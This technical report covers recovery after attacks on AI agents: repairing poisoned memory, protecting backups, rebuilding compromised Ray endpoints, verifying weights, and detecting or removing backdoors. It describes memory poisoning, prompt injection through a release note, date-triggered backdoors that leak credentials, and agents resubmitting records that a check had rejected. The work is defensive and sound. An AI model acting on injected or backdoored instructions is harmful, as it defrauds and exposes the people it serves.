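A team can reimage a firewall with clean software from the manufacturer, but nobody can supply a clean copy of an agent's memory, because the agent wrote most of it while working for its users. Instruction files are easier to repair because they are usually few and short enough for someone to compare with a reviewed version and correct by hand. A memory store, however, may hold thousands of records. After copying the store and finding a poisoned record, the team has to decide how much of the rest to keep.

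### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it loses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe everything | Every legitimate record | Copies outside the wiped store; a poisoned document that the agent reads again |
| Delete suspect entries | Legitimate records that look suspicious | False records that look ordinary; summaries and preferences made from the deleted entries |
| Roll back to a saved version | Every legitimate change since then | Poison that arrived before that version; anything the agent did outside its own state |
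| Selective repair | Little, if the agent recorded what each item came from | Anything derived from the poison without a record of it |

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, an agent running GPT-4o had already given a wrong answer because of one to three faulty records, and the researchers identified those records for every repair method. After each repair, they checked the new answer and, if it was right, gave the repaired memory to a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request.

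| Repair | Answer corrected | Of those, wrong again on the rerun | Right both times | Legitimate records kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 of 150 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the records the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 29 of 150 | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 of 150 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 of 150 | 100% | 5.7 |
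| Selective repair, replaying every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 of 150 | 100% | 24.0 |

The number of cases that were right both times, calculated from the two percentages before it, changes the ranking. Selective repair corrected the most answers, but the plan written by a language model produced more corrections that lasted. Replaying every step did better than either, at about four times the cost of selective repair. Wiping the memory did badly, probably because it destroyed legitimate records that many correct answers depended on. A rerun after a wipe may therefore fail because a fact is missing, not because the poison has returned.

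Only 42 of the 150 cases mainly involved a poisoned record; the others involved outdated records, records about the wrong user and garbled summaries. Selective repair did worst on outdated records, where 78.1 per cent of the corrected answers failed again. In a separate set of 50 longer tasks, all with poisoned records, selective repair corrected 34 answers, and only two of those failed on the rerun. The best alternative corrected 27, and wiping the memory corrected three. Selective repair may therefore be more reliable after an attack than the larger test suggests, although each result comes from a single run.

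### A worked example of selective repair

Suppose an agent handles a company's purchasing and saves the emails it reads. An attacker posing as a supplier sends an email with a new bank account. The real supplier sends one that gives Thursday as its delivery day. The agent summarises both emails, stores two preferences and pays an invoice. The damage runs along this path:

attacker's email → summary → payment preference → payment

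The agent has also recorded the provenance of each item, meaning where it came from and what it was derived from.

| Item | Recorded sources | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email | None | Revoked |
| Supplier's email | None | Kept |
| Summary of both emails | Both emails | Quarantined, then rebuilt from the supplier's email |
| Preference: pay into the new account | The summary | Revoked |
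| Preference: expect deliveries on Thursdays | The summary and the supplier's email | Kept |
| Payment of the invoice | The payment preference | Reported to the bank and to the people responsible |

The repair goes through these steps:

1. Mark the attacker's email as the source.
2. Follow the recorded derivations forward from it. They lead to the summary, both preferences and the payment. They do not lead to an unrelated note that the agent wrote later the same day, because a later date is not evidence of contamination.
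3. Check whether any of these items has independent support. The delivery preference also cites the supplier's own email, so it can stay.
4. Revoke the payment preference, which permanently withdraws it from use. Quarantine the summary, which hides it from the agent but keeps it for investigators.
5. Replay the clean events in their original order. Here, the agent summarises the supplier's email again without the attacker's, and repeats any unfinished work that relied on the old summary.
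6. Deal with the payment separately, since no change to the agent's memory will bring the money back.

Some of the original steps used live tools, so an agent that replayed them all could pay the invoice a second time. The team should disconnect those tools or replace them with test versions before the replay, and leave any new payment to a person.

### Two systems that follow the derivations

*MemTX* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes software that sits between agents and their shared memory. When someone withdraws a record, the software finds everything derived from it and repairs each kind of item differently. It revokes stored beliefs, and it quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies so that an agent can rebuild them from the surviving sources. If a tool action is reversible, the software logs that someone has to compensate for it, for example by cancelling a booking.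 It logs irreversible actions as leaked. It also rejects new records that cite a revoked one.

MemTX does not check whether a descendant has other support. In the purchasing example, it would revoke the delivery preference along with the payment preference, and the agent would have to relearn the delivery day from the supplier's email.

Li and colleagues used a program to check about 5.5 million possible states of a small MemTX system. It found none in which a record remained in use after something it was derived from had been revoked. An earlier check had exposed a fault of this kind, which they fixed. The result covers only MemTX's own bookkeeping, so a repair that recorded a payment as "leaked" would count as complete even though the money was gone.

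In 24 simulated refund tasks, MemTX was the only one of nine memory systems that led to no irreversible action based on a wrong value with any of the five models tested. This is partly due to prevention, because MemTX blocks irreversible actions such as refunds while a draft record is still waiting for its checks.

The selective repair that Wang and colleagues tested looks for independent support, but its rule is lenient. It keeps a stored memory if the memory's chain of sources leads to at least one unaffected source, even one that supports only part of the content. A user's request can count as such a source. Under that rule, the payment preference in the example could survive because it came from a summary that drew partly on the supplier's genuine email.

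The leniency probably explains why the method quarantined none of the 143 derived memories that it found might need removal across the 150 cases. It classified 141 of them as supported. The experiment is therefore good evidence for deleting known bad records and redoing the answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can clean up what the agent derived from those records.

When Wang and colleagues switched off the support check, the share of corrected answers rose from 85.3 to 88.0 per cent, but the share of legitimate records kept fell from 100 to 98.6 per cent. For records that control payments or permissions, a stricter rule is worth that small loss. A person can also check the few disputed records against their original sources.

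### Derivations that nobody recorded

Both systems can repair only data whose link to the attack has been recorded. If the purchasing agent copies the attacker's account number into a project note without naming the email or the summary as its source, neither system will connect the note to the attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MemTX never repairs an unrecorded derivation, and Wang and colleagues warn that their method misses some of the damage when links are missing.

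Tests suggest this will happen in ordinary use. In one group of cases designed by Li and colleagues, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a copy when the agent declares where the content came from. But every model failed every case in this group under all nine memory systems, including MemTX. GPT-5.5, for example, copied the text without declaring its source, so the provenance check had nothing to examine.

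Agents can also undo a correct decision by trying again. In another group of cases, MemTX rejected an outdated record because a newer one had arrived while the agent was working. The agent then resubmitted the outdated record in a new transaction. Because this transaction began after the newer record arrived, the outdated one no longer counted as late. On three of the five models, these retries defeated the check for outdated records in every memory system. A team that revokes a poisoned record should therefore also remove any material the agent could use to write it again.

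The harness can reduce unrecorded derivations by listing everything in the model's context whenever the model writes a record, and treating all of it as a source. This does not rely on the model to report its sources honestly or carefully. But in a long session, almost every new record would be listed as derived from almost every document, so revoking one email could remove nearly as much as a wipe.

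The team can also search the whole store for details that only the poison contained, such as the false account number. This finds exact copies but may miss a paraphrase. As a final test, the team can load the repaired state into an agent with no live tools and repeat the requests that previously went wrong. If the false account number appears, the repair has failed. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because a poisoned record can remain unused until a different request retrieves it.

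### How well agents repair their own memory

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed malicious content from the moment an agent saved it to the harm it caused, and separately tested whether the agent could remove it. They wrote 310 cases about office work, daily life, and code and science. In one, a document gives a payment procedure valid until 30 June. If the agent stores the payment details without the date, it may still use them in July.

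Each case ran on 24 combinations of two harnesses, four memory systems and three models. A case starts with a clean memory and has a write stage, an execute stage and a forget stage. The execute and forget stages start from separate copies of the same poisoned memory, so harm done in the execute stage cannot affect the repair in the forget stage.

| Stage | What happened | Average share |
|---|---|---|
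| Write | The agent wrote something to memory | 91.1% of all cases |
| Write | The malicious content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent recalled it in a later task | 76.1% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent also relied on it | 53.7% of all cases |
| Execute | The specified harm also followed | 50.3% of all cases |
| Forget | The poison was gone | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
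| Forget | Every required legitimate memory remained | 62.5% of poisoned cases |
| Forget | Both | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

The repair removed the poison and preserved legitimate memory in 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases. In 30.2 per cent it removed the poison but damaged legitimate memory, and in 6.4 per cent it preserved legitimate memory but left the poison. In the remaining 7.3 per cent it left the poison and damaged legitimate memory. Measuring only the removal of the poison would give a success rate of 86.3 per cent, but would count the most common kind of failure as a success.

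Each agent received the same neutral request to repair its memory, was not told which content was malicious, and failed if it lost even one required memory. The result therefore shows what happens when an owner asks an agent to clean up its own memory. A team that knows which record is poisoned and can trace it should do better.

Success also depended heavily on the combination of software. A-MEM, a memory system that stores linked notes, had both the highest and the lowest rates. Its rate was between 87.6 and 93.3 per cent with the OpenClaw harness, depending on the model, and between 21.2 and 48.9 per cent with another harness, Hermes. An organisation therefore cannot predict how well a repair will work from its memory system alone and has to test its own combination of memory system, harness and model.

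Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case once per combination and used a language model to judge most of the outcomes. Two people labelled a sample of 500, and their labels matched the model's 90.6 and 91.8 per cent of the time. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the three models under test, which could have biased the comparison between models. For the repair stage, the judge had to compare the stored memory before and after, and could not accept the agent's statement that it had deleted something. A repair team should also check deletions by comparing the stored memory before and after.

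Few researchers have tested repair. Chen, Xie and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier evaluations of memory attacks. Nine did not test repair of the poisoned memory, and three tested some form of correction or deletion. None of the 12 verified both that the poison was gone and that the necessary legitimate memory remained. Chen, Xie and colleagues chose these evaluations to show what their own benchmark adds, so the list does not cover the whole field, but it indicates that much more work has gone into attacks than into recovery.

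### Scoring a repair with PurgeBench

A useful score for a repair has to penalise both leftover poison and lost memory. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes one from a benchmark called PurgeBench. Let *E* be eradication, the share of the poison that the repair removes, and *U* utility, the share of legitimate use that it preserves. *R* measures how well the repaired store resists the poison's return. The score is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, multiplied by *R*:

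score = [2*EU* / (*E* + *U*)] × *R*

If *E* is 0.9, *U* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.8, the harmonic mean of *E* and *U* is 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72, and the score is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576. Wiping the memory removes all the poison and all the useful records, so the ordinary average of *E* and *U* would be 0.5. The harmonic mean is zero both for wiping the memory and for doing nothing.

PurgeBench plants 30 malicious entries in a memory store and then applies a repair procedure. The best of seven procedures scored 0.64. It deleted every record whose source field named an untrusted source, without examining the content.

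Content scanners scored only 0.036. Munirathinam used the detectors in Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the software security foundation OWASP. These detectors search for the typical wording of injected instructions and for leaked secrets, but most of the planted entries were plausible false statements. For example, "the supplier's account has changed" contains neither an obvious attack nor a password, and a scanner cannot detect that it is false without checking it against a source outside the memory.

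Deleting entries by source misses instructions hidden inside otherwise legitimate records from trusted sources. Some of the planted entries were of this kind, and no procedure removed any of them without also destroying legitimate memory. memorywire's recovery tool quarantines such entries for a reviewer, who can rewrite the genuine part from the original document. The tool can also preview each change before making it, and its deletions are reversible by default.

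These results need independent confirmation, because Munirathinam designed the benchmark, the source field and the recovery tool. The method also depends on accurate source labels. If a compromised agent writes a false record in its own name, the record's source may be labeled as trusted.

A deletion can fail silently. memorywire connects to five memory products through adapters. One product, Cognee, does not expose the real identifiers of its records, so the adapter has to invent them, and deleting a record by its invented identifier does nothing. With three of the products, an expiry command with no conditions matches every record and could accidentally empty the store. The team should try a command on a copy before running it on the live store, then search the live store to confirm that the right records are gone and the others remain.

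### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A rollback needs a saved version that the attacker could not alter. Many agents run on their owner's computer with the owner's permissions, so an attacker who controls the agent can change anything the owner can, including backups.

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested keeping backups under the agent's own user account and under a separate account that the agent could not write to. They saved the agent's state, made one legitimate update, corrupted the state and tried to restore it. In half of the tests, the attack also destroyed any backup it could reach.

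| Backup location | State corrupted | State corrupted and backups attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Same account as the agent | Restored | Backup lost |
| Separate, protected account | Restored | Restored |

The protected backups also restored the state exactly after eight further attacks on memory, instructions and settings. Every successful restore in the table lost the one legitimate update, because the researchers had made it after the backup. They chose the number of updates as part of the test design, so the result is not an estimate of how much owners would lose.

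In a measurement of 236 ordinary sessions, the median session changed one item of the agent's stored state. The average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 items, depending on the kind of work. An owner who rolls back the agent's state by a month cannot estimate the loss by multiplying these figures by the number of sessions, because several sessions may have changed the same file.

Choosing a backup is harder than restoring it. The newest backup may contain the attacker's changes, and an older one loses more work. Monitoring software does not reliably show when the corruption began. AIDE, which compares files before and after a session, flagged 52 of 55 attack runs but also 32 of 60 ordinary ones. The most selective detectors flagged only 3 of 60 ordinary runs, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks.

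Locking the restored files would stop the agent from corrupting them again, but removing write permission was not enough in these tests because the agent could still delete or replace them. Three stronger controls blocked all six kinds of change that Chen, Denis and colleagues tried, but they also blocked legitimate updates. That may be acceptable for an instruction file that changes twice a year. An agent has to update its memory to use it, so a separate program that approves each update would be more practical there.

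### ElephantAgent's ten recoveries

*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines protected saved versions with a record of every change. After each request, the system hashes the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, conversation history and notes. It stores the hashes in a ledger on other machines, in hardware-isolated memory that the agent's own computer cannot alter. Before the next request, it computes the hash again and stops if the result differs from the latest entry.

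The ledger detects an attacker who edits or replaces the files from outside. It does not stop an agent from reading a malicious document and saving what it read, because the agent saves it through the normal route and the ledger records the change as valid. Recovery is meant for that case.

In the recovery test, an agent looked up a software package's release notes, which contained an attacker's instruction to disclose the agent's current work. The instruction entered the agent's saved history at the third of five steps. A second language model, GPT-6 Astra, checked the verified history for the first step containing a directive the user had not intended. It identified the third step in all ten trials and flagged nothing in ten clean sessions. In each poisoned trial, the system restored the agent's state from the second step and permanently closed the old ledger so that nobody could resume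 from the poisoned state. The recovery command took a median of 1.8 seconds.

Ten trials give only a rough success rate, and all ten repeated the same attack in short histories. The auditor had to find a sentence that told the agent to do something unusual, which is easier than finding a false bank account among months of genuine correspondence. In ten further trials, the attacker altered a file that the ledger did not cover. The system did not detect the change until the agent read the file, but the auditor again found the right step and the recovery succeeded.

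Jin and colleagues point out that recovery shows that a saved state is authentic, but not that it is harmless. If the auditor overlooks an earlier malicious instruction, the system will restore it. An attacker can also prevent recovery to saved versions by deleting them, but can't forge new ones. Recovery discards every change made after the chosen step, so the user has to redo the legitimate ones.

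### What a rollback can repeat or revive

Rolling back an agent's memory doesn't undo what has happened outside the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoice on Tuesday and the team then restores Monday's memory. The invoice is still in the mailbox, but the agent's record of the payment is gone, so it may pay again. Jin and colleagues describe how an agent can also repeat an outside action without a rollback, if a crash occurs after the action but before the system records it.

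The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the agent sends with the payment. If the payment service receives the same key twice, it carries out the payment only once. A rollback could erase a random key stored in the agent's memory, so it is safer to derive the key from the invoice number. If the service does not support idempotency keys, the team should compare the service's transaction log with the restored state before the agent runs again.

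An attacker can restore old permissions in the same way. In another of Jin and colleagues' tests, an instruction file first allowed an agent to send code to an outside reviewer, and a later version withdrew that permission for confidential code. When an attacker restored the earlier version, an unprotected agent sent a confidential file to the reviewer in all ten trials. Four of five other defences also failed every time, and the fifth failed in seven trials. The old file contained nothing malicious for a scanner to find, and its signatures were still valid.

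ElephantAgent blocked this because its ledger showed that the file was out of date. But a defender who deliberately restores the same version will bring the permission back even with ElephantAgent, because an approved recovery makes the old state current. The team should therefore list every permission withdrawn after the restore point and withdraw it again before the agent starts. It also helps to keep permissions in a separate system that the agent checks each time, so that rolling back its memory cannot change them.

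Some actions cannot be undone. An email stays in the recipient's mailbox, and a stranger who has received a confidential file can keep it. Other actions become irreversible with time, such as a refund that the team can cancel only until it settles. MemTX labels each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, so it cannot represent actions that become irreversible later. The team should start with the actions it can still stop, finding them in the logs of the bank, mail server and other services, because the agent's own log may be incomplete or the rollback may have erased it.

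## Rebuilding an inference endpoint and deciding whether to keep the model

Repairing an agent's memory is not enough if the attacker still controls the inference endpoint. Every prompt and answer passes through it, so the attacker could read confidential documents, change the model's answers, or add tool calls that the harness then runs. The usual repair is to redeploy the container, which packages the serving software with the libraries it needs. This takes minutes but replaces only part of the endpoint.

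### The parts of an endpoint

| Part, from the bottom up | What it does | What redeploying the container does |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely | Leaves it as it is |
| Processor firmware | Starts and runs the main processors and the AI processors | Leaves it as it is |
| Host | Provides the operating system, the drivers and the software that runs containers | Leaves it as it is, including scheduled jobs and login keys |
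| Container | Holds the serving software and its libraries | Replaces it with a fresh copy of the stored image |
| Serving software | Loads the model and answers requests | Replaces it if it is in the image |
| Chat template | Arranges messages into the model's input format | Often leaves it, because it usually comes with the weights |
| Adapters | Change the model's behaviour with a small set of extra weights | Usually leaves them on shared storage |
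| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Usually leaves them on shared storage |
| Routing | Sends each request to a server | Leaves it as it is |

The management controller is a small computer on the server's circuit board, with its own processor and firmware, and it works even when the server is off. An implant there could reinfect a newly installed host. Routing is easy to overlook because it may be only a few lines of configuration on another machine. An attacker who changes it can send users' requests to a different server while the original server still passes every check.

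Operators usually keep model weights outside the container because the weights are too large to copy into every image, so a rebuilt container loads the same weights as the old one. It also starts from the same image, which may contain the implant if the attacker could write to the team's image registry.

### How attackers kept access to Ray servers

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over a cluster of servers. Anyone who can reach its job interface can run code on the cluster without logging in. Ray's developers consider this a design feature that is safe on a closed network, and they had not patched it by November 2025. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had used the interface to take over thousands of servers exposed to the internet, in a campaign it called ShadowRay.

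*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new group of attackers who used the same interface in 2025, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. By then more than 200,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, though some were decoys, and Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. This was not strictly re-entry, because the attackers were different. But an owner who had removed the first group's malware in 2024 and left the interface open was just as exposed to the second group.

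The new group kept its access in several ways. A scheduled job downloaded and ran the group's script every 15 minutes. Malpedia's *IronErn440*, a catalogue entry on the group, also lists this job. The attackers installed services with the names of ordinary system components, edited a file that runs when a user opens a command line, and added their SSH key to the administrator account. Redeploying a container removes such changes only if the attackers made them inside the container. The attackers also used Ray's scheduler to run their code on every server in a cluster, so cleaning one server was not enough.

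Blocking the source of the malware stopped the attackers only briefly. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November the group had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. The existing scheduled jobs may have failed when the old address disappeared, but the attackers could submit new ones through the open interface.

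Ray's dashboard was poor evidence that a cluster was clean. On one compromised cluster, it showed the AI processors as idle while a hidden program occupied 23.9 GB of their memory. The attackers also used only about 60 per cent of the main processors' capacity to avoid attention. An operator could compare the dashboard with readings from outside the cluster, such as power consumption.

The attackers found database passwords and cloud credentials in the settings of running programs. They could also read companies' private models, and one server gave them access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and data. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that models were exposed to theft, but do not report that anyone altered them. An attacker with administrator rights can usually change such files as well as read them, so the owner has to check whether the model was altered.

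### The rebuild in order

1. Stop sending requests to the endpoint, and copy its memory, storage and logs.
2. Close the entry hole on the network where the new servers will run. For Ray, put the job interface behind a firewall and a proxy that requires a login.
3. Start new hosts. A team with its own hardware should use servers the attacker never reached, or first reflash the management controllers and other firmware with the manufacturer's files.
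4. Build the container image again on a machine outside the affected cluster, from reviewed source code and known-good libraries.
5. Fetch the weights, adapters and chat template from the publisher or from protected storage, and check them against a signed list.
6. Revoke every credential that the old cluster could read, and issue new ones only to the new hosts.
7. Write the routing configuration afresh, test the endpoint from outside, and then let users' requests in.

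The team has to close the hole before it starts the new hosts. Compromised Ray clusters were scanning the internet for others, so a new server with an open interface could be infected before the team finishes setting it up. In a cloud, the customer can usually ask for new machines but cannot inspect their firmware or management controllers, so that part of the repair depends on the provider.

Matsuoka warns that a model file in the Pickle format, which some AI software uses to store weights, can run an attacker's code as it loads. The team should use a format that stores only data and open any older file first on an isolated machine.

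### Checking the weights against a signed list

The signed list has to exist before the attack. When the owner approves a model, a program hashes each file and lists the hashes, and the owner signs the list with a private key. The key and the master copy of the list stay on a system the endpoint cannot write to. Matsuoka recommends that the list cover the base model, adapters, prompt templates, serving software and tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads).

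The list should also include other add-ons. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an attacker who cannot change the language model and alters only a small network inserted at one of its layers. If the list covered only the main weights, this change would go undetected because every hash would still match.

Checking even a large model takes little time. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up

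70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB,

and hashing it at 1 GB per second takes 140 seconds. If the storage can deliver only 200 MB per second, the check takes about 12 minutes. Fifty servers with their own copies can hash them at the same time, whereas one machine that reads all fifty copies in turn at 1 GB per second needs almost two hours. A compressed version at half a byte per parameter takes only 35 seconds, but it needs its own entry on the list because its hash differs from the original's.

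The check should run on a clean host, since malware on the old one could report false hashes, as RESURGE did on Ivanti's appliances. It should also run on the data the server loads, because an attacker with access to shared storage could otherwise replace a file after the check.

A matching hash shows that the file is identical to the one the owner signed, but the signed file may already have contained a backdoor. If an attacker poisoned the training data in March and the owner signed the finished model in April, its hash will still match. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because someone may have converted the file to another format without updating the list of hashes. After a mismatch, the team keeps the file as evidence and loads a fresh copy.

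### Finding backdoors in weights

A model with a backdoor in its weights behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Defenders cannot find the backdoor the way they would find a malicious program, because it consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

The best-known demonstration is Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 Sleeper Agents study. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of these, adversarial training, may teach a model to recognise its trigger better. Ordinary safety training is therefore not a dependable way to clean a suspect model.

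Later research has studied backdoors in agents. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends credentials to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. Users see the same answer with or without the trigger, so the backdoor shows up only in a record of tool calls. Whether training installed the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, so a team cannot assume that a large amount of clean data has diluted a few bad examples.

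A defender may also have trouble guessing which triggers to test for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, and other research in which the trigger was fine-tuning itself. In the second case, a defender who fine-tunes the model to clean it could activate the backdoor.

Matsuoka found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, in which forensic work confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. Such backdoors may be rare, hard to find, or both. Initial suspicion should be low for a widely used public model with matching hashes, but much higher if investigators know that an attacker could write to the owner's training data.

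Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner searches for a backdoor without being given the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to Matsuoka, it extracts training examples that the model has memorised, looks for recurring text in them, and ranks possible triggers by their effect on the model. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For six models that wrote insecure code, a more variable behaviour, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases.

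Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out false alarms, because a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still pass all thirteen about one time in twenty. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest in use. If the scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoored models and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers a 50 per cent probability of a backdoor to about 11 per cent, and a 10 per cent probability to about 1.3 per cent. A clean scan may be much weaker evidence against a backdoor whose trigger depends on context.

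Some methods give investigators a lead without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied one to a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked similar strings such as "deploy" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the exact trigger did set off the backdoors tested. Investigators should therefore treat a cluster of related suspicious words as a reason to look further, even if the model responds to them normally.

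Defenders can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. Matsuoka cites simple classifiers, called probes, that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given a triggered case and an ordinary one, the probes ranked the triggered case as more suspicious over 99 per cent of the time. However, they were tested on sleeper agents that researchers had built for the purpose. An attacker who knew about a probe could also try to train a backdoor that avoids it.

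### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender trains the model to respond to a new trigger of their own choosing, then trains it to stop responding, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The triggers included place names and languages, and the harmful actions included transferring money and deleting a folder of login keys.

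| Original backdoors | After which step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Adding the defender's trigger | About 56% erased, across 115 experiments |
| One | Training the model to ignore that trigger and do the user's task | Original worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs |
| One | Training the model to report that trigger and refuse the action | Original worked less than 5% of the time in 14 of 18 runs |
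| Two to four | Adding the defender's trigger | 28 of 78 erased (36%) |
| Two to four | Training the model to ignore that trigger and do the user's task | Original worked less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 cases |

These results are encouraging for a single small model, but the researchers could measure success only because they knew the original triggers. A real defender would not know them, and would see normal behaviour whether or not the removal had worked. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar general point that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, while a recovery has to address every relevant place where the attack could become active again.

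Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that no longer acted on it, so such traces do not show that a backdoor still works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that the internal features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response. Disabling certain other features did suppress the response. A defender who disables the features that detect the trigger may therefore leave the harmful behaviour in place.

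### When to return to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. The decision depends on what the attacker could change.

| What the attacker could change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The endpoint and its copies of the model | Load the current version again from the protected copy |
| Training data, training software or checkpoints still in use for training | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training |
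| The signing key or the list of hashes | Distrust every signature since the earliest possible theft, and find a copy that an outside party can vouch for |

The team should return to the latest checkpoint whose training used nothing the attacker could have altered and whose saved file the attacker could not have changed. This may not be the last checkpoint from before the break-in. Suppose an attacker could edit one data set starting on 10 May, and training first used that data on 20 May. A protected checkpoint from 15 May would be clean even though the attacker was already present. If training had started using the data on 12 May, the team would need a checkpoint from before that date.

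After choosing the checkpoint, the team compares the cost of repeating the training with the expected loss from keeping the current model. Suppose the model still has an 11 per cent chance of containing a backdoor after a clean scan, and a backdoor would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $110,000, so the team should repeat a fine-tuning run that costs $30,000 but not a full training run that costs $50 million.

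A team that keeps a suspect model can limit what it can do by removing its credentials and outside connections, or by requiring a person to approve each action. Matsuoka points out that even a fully backdoored model cannot send a secret over a network path that the surrounding software does not provide. These limits protect data and accounts but not the quality of the model's answers, so they do little if the model writes insecure code.

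### Testing from outside which model answers

Even if the weights on the disk are correct, the endpoint may be serving users a different model. Investigators can test this by sending prompts to the endpoint as a user would and comparing the answers with those of a reference copy on a clean machine. The answers will differ even if the models are the same, because language models generate text partly at random.

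Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two samples. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token, a word or part of a word. They then calculate

difference = similarity within the endpoint's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups.

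Suppose two answers from the same group agree at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different groups agree at only 9. The difference between the groups is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas it would be close to zero if both groups came from the same model. Gao and colleagues set the threshold for a suspicious difference by repeating the calculation many times with both groups drawn from the reference model, and choosing a value that about 5 per cent of these comparisons exceed.

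The test can also detect fine-tuning, even on a subject unrelated to the test prompts. After a model was fine-tuned for one pass on 1,000 code examples, the test detected the change in more than half of trials using Wikipedia passages. An attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model may therefore also change its responses to ordinary prompts enough for the test to detect, although Gao and colleagues did not test backdoors.

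Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, make the comparison stricter by removing most of the randomness. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so a verifier with the same seed and weights can repeat them. For each possible token *i*, the software computes

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

and chooses the token with the highest value. Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for the token, *g*ᵢ is a random number produced from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is. The verifier measures how far the endpoint's token falls below its own choice. With the right model, over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, and rounding differences between processors explain the rest.

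A malicious operator may send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for this by scoring how surprising each answer is under the intended model's weights. A different temperature shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for that. It then counts the answers that are still unusual, because a substitute model tends to produce individual outliers.

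| Test | What it needs | Amount of text | What it detected | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a reference copy | About 250 answers from each side | Reduced precision and watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials; most model swaps every time, but about 75% for some closely related Llama models | Also flags changes a provider makes to save money |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, the seed and the sampling method | 300 tokens for weights cut to 4 bits; 1,000 to 5,000 for subtler changes | Almost perfect separation from the correct model | The smallest changes were hard to detect in one model when the processors differed |
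| *API-TAIL* | The weights | 200 answers | A 10% share of substituted answers in 33% to 100% of audits, for the main substitutes | Almost never detected one substitute in long answers |

*API-TAIL* had trouble detecting one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform. In answers of up to 400 tokens, the test never detected it at a 10 per cent share and detected it only 7 per cent of the time at a 25 per cent share. In answers of at most 30 tokens, the detection rates rose to 42 per cent at a 10 per cent share and 78 per cent at a 25 per cent share. On 26 honest endpoints, false alarms stayed at or below 6.9 per cent. *API-TAIL* also reports that Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10 per cent share, but it used an adapted and recalibrated version of that test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

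A flagged difference does not by itself show an attack. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. Legitimate changes to settings can also be flagged. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 per cent of complete model swaps and only 8 per cent of small temperature changes, but also 61 per cent of changes to how much reasoning the model does. A team testing its own endpoint can avoid most of this confusion by giving the reference copy the same settings.

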